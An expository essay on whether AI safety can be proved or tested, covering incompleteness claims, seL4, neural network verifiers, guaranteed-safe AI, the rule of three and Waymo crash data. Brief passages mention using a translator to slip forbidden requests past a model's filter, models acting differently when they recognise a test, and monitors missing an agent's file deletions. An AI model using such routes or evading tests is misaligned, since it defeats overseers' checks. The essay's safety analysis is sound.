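Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification fails once a case contains too much information. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of digits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Liu (2018), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, introduces the idea by comparing two possible results of 15 coin tosses, 111111111111111 and 100110110001010. The difference is clearer with a million tosses.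 A very short program can print a million ones, but for most random sequences of that length, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n binary digits have a complexity below n − 10.

Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. He assumes that compliant strings are common, making up at least some fixed fraction of all strings at infinitely many lengths. This ensures that some compliant strings are very complex. The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan's theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

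P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theory could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search the theory's proofs until it found one of these statements for a given n, and print the x in it. The program only needs to contain the rules of the theory and the number n, which takes about 30 binary digits to write down if n is a billion. For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n digits, yet it prints x. This contradicts K(x) > n, which means that no program of n digits or fewer can print x.

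Hasan wrongly infers from this that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The theorem rules out proving that a case is both compliant and complex, and the obstacle is proving that it is complex. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that no such theory can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Proving compliance alone, P(x), may be easy. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h, the input is an hour of random camera noise and the output is "drive at 30". The case is very complex, but proving compliance only requires showing that 30 is less than 50. If a computer can check the policy case by case, a theory that can carry out calculations can prove every true P(x) in this way.

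The threshold depends on the theory and limits what that theory can prove about complexity itself, so it does not mark a point at which a particular AI system becomes too complex to verify. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but he already defines verification as the existence of such a proof.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's incompleteness theorems with chaos and claims that no agent can compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. He sketches an argument but doesn't prove the claim. To derive it from the halting problem, he would have to show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment in which the agent's prediction horizon reveals whether the program stops. He writes only that the two problems are related. He also cites Gödel's second theorem,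 that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but he doesn't connect consistency with the accuracy of forecasts.

An agent can easily calculate its horizon in some environments. Under the doubling rule, a starting error of 2⁻²⁰ reaches one quarter after 18 steps. Ganguly's general claim may still be true, since Moore proved that no method can compute the Lyapunov exponent of every system he constructed. But it would then be another result about all environments together, and would not establish what an agent can know about its own environment.

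David Wolpert, who doubted that undecidability matters in practice, has proved a different limit on self-prediction. According to Scientific American, he showed that no device inside the universe can predict the universe's whole future, however powerful the device is and under almost any laws of physics.

### A kernel written to be proved

CSER mentions an operating system as an example of successful verification. The best-known case is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. The proof has about 200,000 lines, for about 8,700 lines of code, and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools it required.

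The proof relies on *invariants*, which are statements that are true at the start and that every operation keeps true. One invariant might be that no program can write to another's memory without permission. If each of the kernel's operations preserves this, it stays true after any sequence of operations, and nobody has to run the sequence to check. Klein and colleagues designed the kernel with the proof in mind, avoiding features of C that are hard to reason about, such as "goto", which makes a program jump to another place in its code.

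Some programs can be formally verified even though they are written in a language that can express any computation. C is such a language, and Rice's theorem applies to the set of all C programs, but people wrote seL4 in C so that they could prove things about it. Yet Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification for superintelligence partly because such a machine would be written in a language of this kind.

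A later proof showed that programs running on seL4 can't change memory they have no permission to change, whatever code they contain. People can prove that any attempt to delete protected files will fail, even though nobody can decide for every program whether it will make such an attempt.

A *compiler*, which translates a program into machine code, could still introduce errors into a verified program. To prevent this, Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's behaviour. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several compilers with millions of random programs and found errors in all of them, but CompCert's were only in parts that the proof did not cover.

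Such proofs hold only if their assumptions do. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as described, but in 2018 researchers disclosed flaws called Spectre and Meltdown that let programs on many common processors read memory without permission. Permissions are also much easier to specify than harm. A machine allowed to send e-mail can do a lot of damage without breaking any rule the kernel enforces.

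### Building from parts that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI systems from the start so that a required property can be proved. The method begins with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combines them only by operations that provably preserve it. This gives an infinite family of systems that have the property by construction.

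The property they stress most is halting, which can be easy to guarantee. Nobody knows whether a program that applies the Collatz rule until it reaches 1 stops for every starting number. If the program is limited to 10,000 steps, it always stops, though possibly before reaching 1. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always halts, and so does a chain of such networks. An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never halt, but a counter that ends the loop after a set number of rounds guarantees that it will.

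A language model does a fixed amount of computing for each word or piece of a word it produces, and developers routinely limit the length of its answers, so useful learned systems can meet the halting requirement. A guarantee of halting has little value alone, because a machine can delete a company's files and then halt. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes other properties decidable but does not make the machine safe.

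Even when questions about a network can be decided in principle, deciding them may be infeasible. If the network's input has L binary digits, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, but for a black-and-white image of only 28 by 28 dots, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs. Cleverer methods can avoid testing every input, but Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* work in progress showing that even simplified forms of a system's verification of itself are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

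Melo and colleagues offer a less demanding method, in which a *judge* function examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one that it accepts. The combined system provably never produces an output that the judge rejects, and the proof requires no knowledge of how the network works. But somebody still has to prove that the judge always halts and that every output it accepts is safe. If the output is a program, the judge is a verifier, and a sound judge will have to reject some harmless programs. Existing filters for language models work in a similar way, but Melo and colleagues note that developers train these filters on examples and have no proof that they catch everything.

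Safety is also harder to preserve than halting when engineers combine components. Melo and colleagues describe how a user could use a translator to disguise a forbidden request as one that the model accepts, and then to translate the answer back. The translator and the model might each be harmless alone. The judge must therefore examine the system's final output and know what will happen to it afterwards.

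They also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with time from the machine's reward, so that continuing would eventually lose more reward than it could gain. Unlike the counter, this guarantees halting only if the machine pursues the reward its makers wrote down. Melo and colleagues set out to determine whether trained machines do so.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof about one finite machine is not enough if the machine can change itself. He accepts that safety is decidable for any fixed finite system, though the computation may be infeasible. But he argues that a machine that keeps changing might turn into any finite system, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether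 it is true in all finite systems.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and certain other conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

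He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This goes beyond his theorem, which again concerns all programs at once. For example, a program could print a number and replace itself each day with one that prints the next number. It would compute a different function every day, yet it is easy to prove that none of its versions would ever delete a file.

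A more capable machine could have a fixed gate that accepts a new version only with a proof that the version is safe and leaves the gate intact. Checking a proof is mechanical and always finishes, even though finding one may be impossible. If the first version is safe and the gate is sound, every later version is safe too.

Gumbau Mezquita considers such proof requirements a sacrifice of generality because he defines a genuine AGI as capable of open-ended self-modification. A machine as capable as people would not obviously need that ability, since people cannot rewrite their own brains at will. But requiring proof will block any safe improvement that nobody has managed to prove safe.

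## Proofs about neural networks and the world they act in

The seL4 kernel's developers wrote its code with a proof in mind, but a trained neural network has no such code. Researchers have still proved useful facts about some networks, including a set that advises aircraft on how to avoid each other.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. In a prototype, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right,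 and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs can take any value within their ranges, so bad advice could lie between the tested cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to cover whole ranges of inputs at once. One property they checked is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed. They proved it for 42 networks in under eight hours. Another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program timed out on four more.

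Katz and colleagues also used the program to find a real fault in one network. When the other aircraft is at a very different height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or give the all-clear. For one input, it did neither and contradicted the original table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

### Neurons that are either on or off

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 *ReLU* neurons each. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum z, then outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Fixing which neurons are on (z positive) and which are off would reduce the whole network to linear equations. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, could then quickly determine whether any input that produces that combination breaks the property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, far too many to try.

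Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, and temporarily lets neurons have outputs that do not match their inputs. It repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off, only after that neuron has needed five repairs. For the property about aircraft directly ahead, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 22, so most of the 300 neurons never needed a split.

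No known method is fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues prove this with a logic puzzle called *3-SAT*. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. To turn it into a network, let each letter be an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is 1 − C. For a condition with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one neuron is enough to compute

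y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. With n conditions, the y's add up to n only if every condition holds. A verifier that can determine whether the network's output ever reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle. A few extra neurons rule out inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1. Checking a suggested solution is easy, since it only requires running the network once.

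### Bounds for two neurons

Many verifiers avoid most of the case-splitting by calculating bounds. The smallest example in the Reluplex paper has one input x and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs are added. The sum is the absolute value of x. (The paper describes the output as identical to the input, which is true only if x is not negative.)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest method, *interval bounds*, puts the sum between 0 and 2. That range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method allows for both neurons being on at once, which can't happen.

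Splitting the input at zero solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the roles are reversed and the sum is again at most 1.

A verifier can also avoid the split by keeping track of x. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, a straight line that touches it at both ends. The sum is therefore at most

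(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

because the two x's cancel. The best current verifiers calculate linear bounds of this kind on graphics chips, and split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them, either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including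 the ones on which Reluplex had run out of time.

The table shows the best result for some of the other sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone's motion is stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifiers of small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the colours do not change the label | 160 of 200 |
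| Classifier of large photographs | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the width of the input range and the way the network was trained also matter. Developers can train image classifiers to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels 57 per cent of its test images correctly. A verifier could prove for only 35 per cent of the test images that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

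Verification tools are still far from handling large language models. None of the competition's problems involves one, and its largest network has 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Transformers, the type of network that language models use, are also especially hard to verify. One set of problems uses two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Even these small networks were simplified, with far fewer layers than usual and a replacement for one standard component.

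The sentence classifier comes closest to language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. For each sentence, researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all the variants' number lists. The verifier then tried to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. It succeeded for 418 boxes and found a wrongly labelled point in the other 662. Such a point may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

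Besides size, another obstacle is stating the desired property in mathematical terms. "The label does not change" is easy to write as an inequality between a network's outputs, but nobody knows how to write "the answer does not help anyone build a weapon" in that form.

A verifier can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months with an AI programming tool, gave none. But the organisers can usually catch a false proof only if another program finds an input that breaks the property, so the absence of recorded errors does not show that a verifier is sound. In the longer term, the organisers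 want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### From the network to the aircraft

Two aircraft could still collide even if every ACAS Xu network had all the properties its designers want. A faulty sensor could report the wrong distance, and the network would give advice suited to that distance instead of the real one. The aircraft might turn more slowly than the designers assumed, or a gust might push it off course. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on the aircraft's motion to verify that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

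*Closed-loop verification* adds a model of the network's surroundings. The verifier starts with a range of possible states, calculates which commands the network could give in them and where those commands could lead, and repeats this for each step. If none of the resulting ranges includes a forbidden state, the system is safe over those steps, provided the model is right.

For example, let x be a drone's distance in metres from its planned path. Without correction, this distance grows by a fifth every second. A network supplies a correction u, and wind adds a push w of at most 0.1 metres in either direction. The distance one second later is

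x′ = 1.2x + u + w

Suppose the network has learned the rule u = −0.7x, and the drone starts within 1 metre of the path. Simple interval bounds put 1.2x within 1.2 metres of zero and u within 0.7 metres, so x′ can be as large as 2 metres. After ten seconds the bound has grown to about 680 metres. As with the two neurons, the bound grows because the method treats dependent quantities as independent. The correction always points back towards the path, and substituting −0.7x for u gives x′ = 0.5x + w. The bound then shrinks to 0.6 metres after one second and 0.4 after two, and settles at 0.2.

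If the correction fails, the drone really could be almost 9 metres off course after ten seconds, so no better method of calculation could make that bound smaller. In a chaotic system without feedback, bounds on the state grow exponentially for the same reason that forecasts fail.

With feedback, a proof can cover a much longer period than any forecast. For example, a drone that starts within 1 metre of its path is within 0.6 metres a second later, so it is still within 1 metre. Repeating this argument shows that the drone never leaves the 1-metre band, although nobody can predict the wind or where in the band the drone will be next week. "Within 1 metre" is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof, and proving it requires checking only a single one-second step.

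Some of the competition's problems work this way. In the drone controller problem, researchers also supply a function V of the drone's state that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the verifier can prove that V falls at every step within some region, the drone must settle down. The problem restricts the drone to a vertical plane and models its motion with a small neural network that researchers trained to approximate the laws of physics. The proof therefore applies to a real drone only if somebody can also bound the error of that approximation.

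One set of problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Camera images are harder to model than wind, because no one can write an equation for everything a camera might see. Researchers therefore trained a second network to generate pictures of the taxiway from the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems in this set. Their proofs cover every picture the second network can generate from inputs within the given ranges. They don't cover a picture with a fuel truck on the taxiway, for example, if that network never learned to generate one.

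### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of reasoning to much more capable machines. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they argue that AI systems similar in importance to critical infrastructure should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their system is safe. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is a co-author.

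Their approach combines a specification and a verifier with a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect its surroundings, including what its makers are unsure about. The verifier must produce a proof that the machine meets the specification according to this model, and others must be able to check that proof. For the drone, the world model is the equation for x′ with its limit on the wind, the specification is that x stays within 1 metre, and the proof is the one-step argument.

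A large, untrusted model could design a small controller, and the verifier would then need a proof only about the controller, not about the large model. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach.

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can deliver what its supporters hope for. He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model it relies on is accurate. He doesn't expect adequate models to become available for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a far more complete model of the human body than any biologist has, and very detailed measurements of the body's starting state. Many harms, such as those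 from manipulating people, also have no precise definition that a verifier could use.

The first two objections resemble Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine intelligence. They are stronger here because a proof about a machine's effects on its surroundings requires a model of those surroundings, while building the machine does not.

Supporters reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is cautious. For example, the drone controller's 1-metre guarantee does not require knowing the wind or the exact starting position. It would hold under pushes of up to 0.5 metres a second. If the position sensor is wrong by up to 20 centimetres, the correction is wrong by up to 14, and the drone still settles within about half a metre of its path.

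This reply is convincing where feedback keeps errors small and someone can specify a believable worst case. Elsewhere, a cautious model can allow for so much that nothing useful can be proved. If the model allows for pushes of 0.6 metres, the one-step argument fails, because 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 1. A verifier whose model allowed for everything a human body might do in response to a new drug could not approve any drug.

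Supporters also suggest starting with narrow domains, such as power grids, where engineers already know what to forbid. In one set of competition problems, a neural network sets the output of power stations, and verifiers check that voltages and the flow through each line stay close to their legal limits even if demand changes a little. The best program settled 68 of 69 problems. Proofs like these could make AI safer to use in power grids and factories, but they do little to ensure the safety of a general assistant that talks to millions of people and writes code for them.

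Another proposal is to keep checking the world model while the machine runs. If a gust pushes the drone further than the model allows, a monitor detects it and a simpler backup controller lands the drone. This reduces the damage from a wrong model, but it requires the monitor to detect the problem in time and the backup to have a safe state it can reach. A drone can usually land, but nobody can undo the effect of a message once it has persuaded its reader, or recover a molecule once it has left the laboratory.

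None of these replies fully answers Dickson's point about harms that nobody can define. In narrow domains, a proof can avoid the problem by using measurable quantities such as voltage in place of "harm". For a machine with general abilities, somebody would have to list every unacceptable effect in mathematical terms, and the proof would not rule out any effect they left out.

### Proving the wrong thing

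A specification can be wrong even when it is short and written by experts. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it settled. The networks turned out to be acceptable, but the property had not allowed for their strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. A network that had just advised a turn might go on doing so even when the other aircraft was distant. This mistake caused a false alarm, but verification gives no warning when a specification is too lenient.

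The same gap exists in pure mathematics, where there are no sensors or gusts to model. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for proving either that smooth solutions always exist or that they can break down. The work took as many as 10,000 AI agents, according to the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

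Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". So a proof can satisfy the official wording of a problem without settling what many mathematicians wanted to know.

Mathematicians also want insight from a proof, which no proof checker tests for. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Klainerman similarly says that machine proofs in general may establish a fact by examining a huge number of cases without showing why it is true.

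A program such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement as written in Lean's language. It does not check whether that statement matches the one in a manuscript or press release. A formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean, where 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers, and where the standard mathematical library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. A Lean proof may also reach the right theorem by a different route from the manuscript. The theorem is then proved, but the manuscript's own argument could still contain a mistake.

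People can deal with much of this by reading. The statement of a theorem and the definitions it uses are often far shorter than the proof, so an expert can compare them with the announcement without following every step. But the drone proof assumes that the wind never pushes the drone more than 0.1 metres in a second, and only measurements can show how often that is true.

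## How much testing can show

Suppose engineers measure the wind at 3,000 separate moments, and it never pushes the drone by more than the 0.1 metres a second that the proof assumes. They still can't conclude that it never will. Let p be the probability that the wind exceeds the limit at any given moment. If the measurements are independent, the probability of n in a row below the limit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers can look for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

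(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. Here the bound is one in 1,000, so the wind could still violate the assumption three or four times in an hour's flight. If the engineers took all their readings on one calm afternoon, the readings are not independent and the rule doesn't apply.

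### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only bounding it, takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

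Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock still concluded that test drives alone cannot establish how often self-driving cars kill or injure people before companies release them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Cars that go on the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but public anger after a crash could end the industry.

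### Ten billion hours of flight control

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

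Programmers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

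Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. If each failure has even a 1 per cent chance of affecting a second version, joint failures happen about a thousand times more often. Butler and Finelli point out that tests could not confirm independence at this level, because joint failures would be far too rare to observe.

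Their argument makes an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet the same standard in a little over a year. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second in use, so testers can't gain time this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

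### Driverless cars and human drivers

Landgrebe and Smith demand proof-like reliability from self-driving cars. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not perfect either. He thinks self-driving cars might cause new kinds of accident, so he would compare their total number of serious accidents with that of human drivers, and would not require the total to be zero.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes such a comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crash counts with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The intervals come from a standard calculation on Waymo's counts that treats the human crash rate as exact.

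| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
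| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The figures include every crash, regardless of who was at fault. This helps explain the last row, since a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The comparison depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo starts from police records of crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

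The human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average vehicle mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, partly answers this objection. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people, and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars in general.

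A separate comparison came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the study assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes, which involved several companies' vehicles, met or might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies roughly 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and a count of that size puts the reduction between about 60 and 76 per cent.

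Results differed between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two results are not directly comparable because the IIHS included crashes without injuries and used the whole urban area as its baseline. The IIHS study is a preprint, and although its judgements are independent, it relies on Waymo's mileage data. Other companies publish too little mileage data for a similar comparison.

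Neither comparison can yet establish whether the cars kill fewer people. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. The three serious crashes in the table may include fatal ones, because Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together and says it has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, but the national rate implies only about half a death over 50 million miles.

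A lower total can also hide a higher risk for some people. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, lists such transfers of risk as one reason why crash rates are only part of safety. In Waymo's data, injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80 per cent, so these groups do not seem to face a higher risk. The categories are too broad to show whether the risk has risen for a smaller group, such as children near schools. American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

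By Rapaport's standard, Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, although nobody has proved that they are safe. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that Waymo's conditions are favourable. The comparison excludes freeways, the cities have hardly any snow, and a car that has trouble interpreting a scene can request information from a person at a remote centre. But after 271 million miles, it is hard to maintain that a car must be as reliable as a proof before it can share a city street with people.

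### Why the calculation fails for general-purpose AI

An AI company can collect trials much faster than a car company, because it can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A million independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million. If the model answered 100 million requests a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a failure can be, and a general-purpose model can cause many more kinds of damage than a car.

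The more serious problem is that the rule of three assumes the trials are a random sample of future use. Waymo's future trips will mostly resemble its past ones, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, which is a form of distribution shift. Some users also deliberately search for requests that make it fail. A flaw that affects one random request in ten million may never appear in testing, but someone who finds it can trigger it with every request.

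Test cases are often less independent than they look. Suppose a company tests 100 dangerous situations, each worded in 100 different ways, and the model passes all 10,000 tests. If the wording makes no difference to how the model responds, the company has effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 3 in 10,000. Failures in use can also be correlated, since every copy of a model has the same flaws.

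Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the software changes. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, and checks each new version separately before release. Combining results is riskier for language models, because a small amount of training can change their behaviour in unrelated areas. GPT-4o, for example, became hostile after training on insecure code. Butler and Finelli add that a system whose failure rate changes while it runs needs even more testing, because testers must estimate the rate separately for each stage. An AI agent's failure rate may change in this way when it works on one task for days.

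Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. An airbag deployment is easy to count, but an expert may need hours to tell whether a long piece of advice was harmful. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case a clean test record is weak evidence of how they behave in use.

### Safety cases

Engineers who can neither prove that a system is safe nor test it enough can combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Waymo prepares a safety case to explain why its cars are ready to drive without a human driver, then uses its crash data to check whether the argument was right.

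For an AI agent with access to a company's files, the main claim might be that it will not permanently destroy the company's records. The evidence could be:

- a formal proof that the operating system never lets the agent change the backups
- 30,000 independent test tasks in which the agent never tried to delete the working files, which puts the rate of attempts below about one in 10,000
- 300 staged attempts at deletion, all of which a monitoring program stopped, so that it probably misses fewer than one in 100

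Multiplying the last two bounds suggests that the agent will delete working files in fewer than one task in a million. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor stops real attempts as reliably as staged ones. If the monitor also fails in the rare situations that lead the agent to try to delete files, it may miss every real attempt, and the bound goes back to one in 10,000. The proof about the backups does not depend on either test, so the company could still restore its records, provided the backups are complete and the hardware works as the proof assumes.

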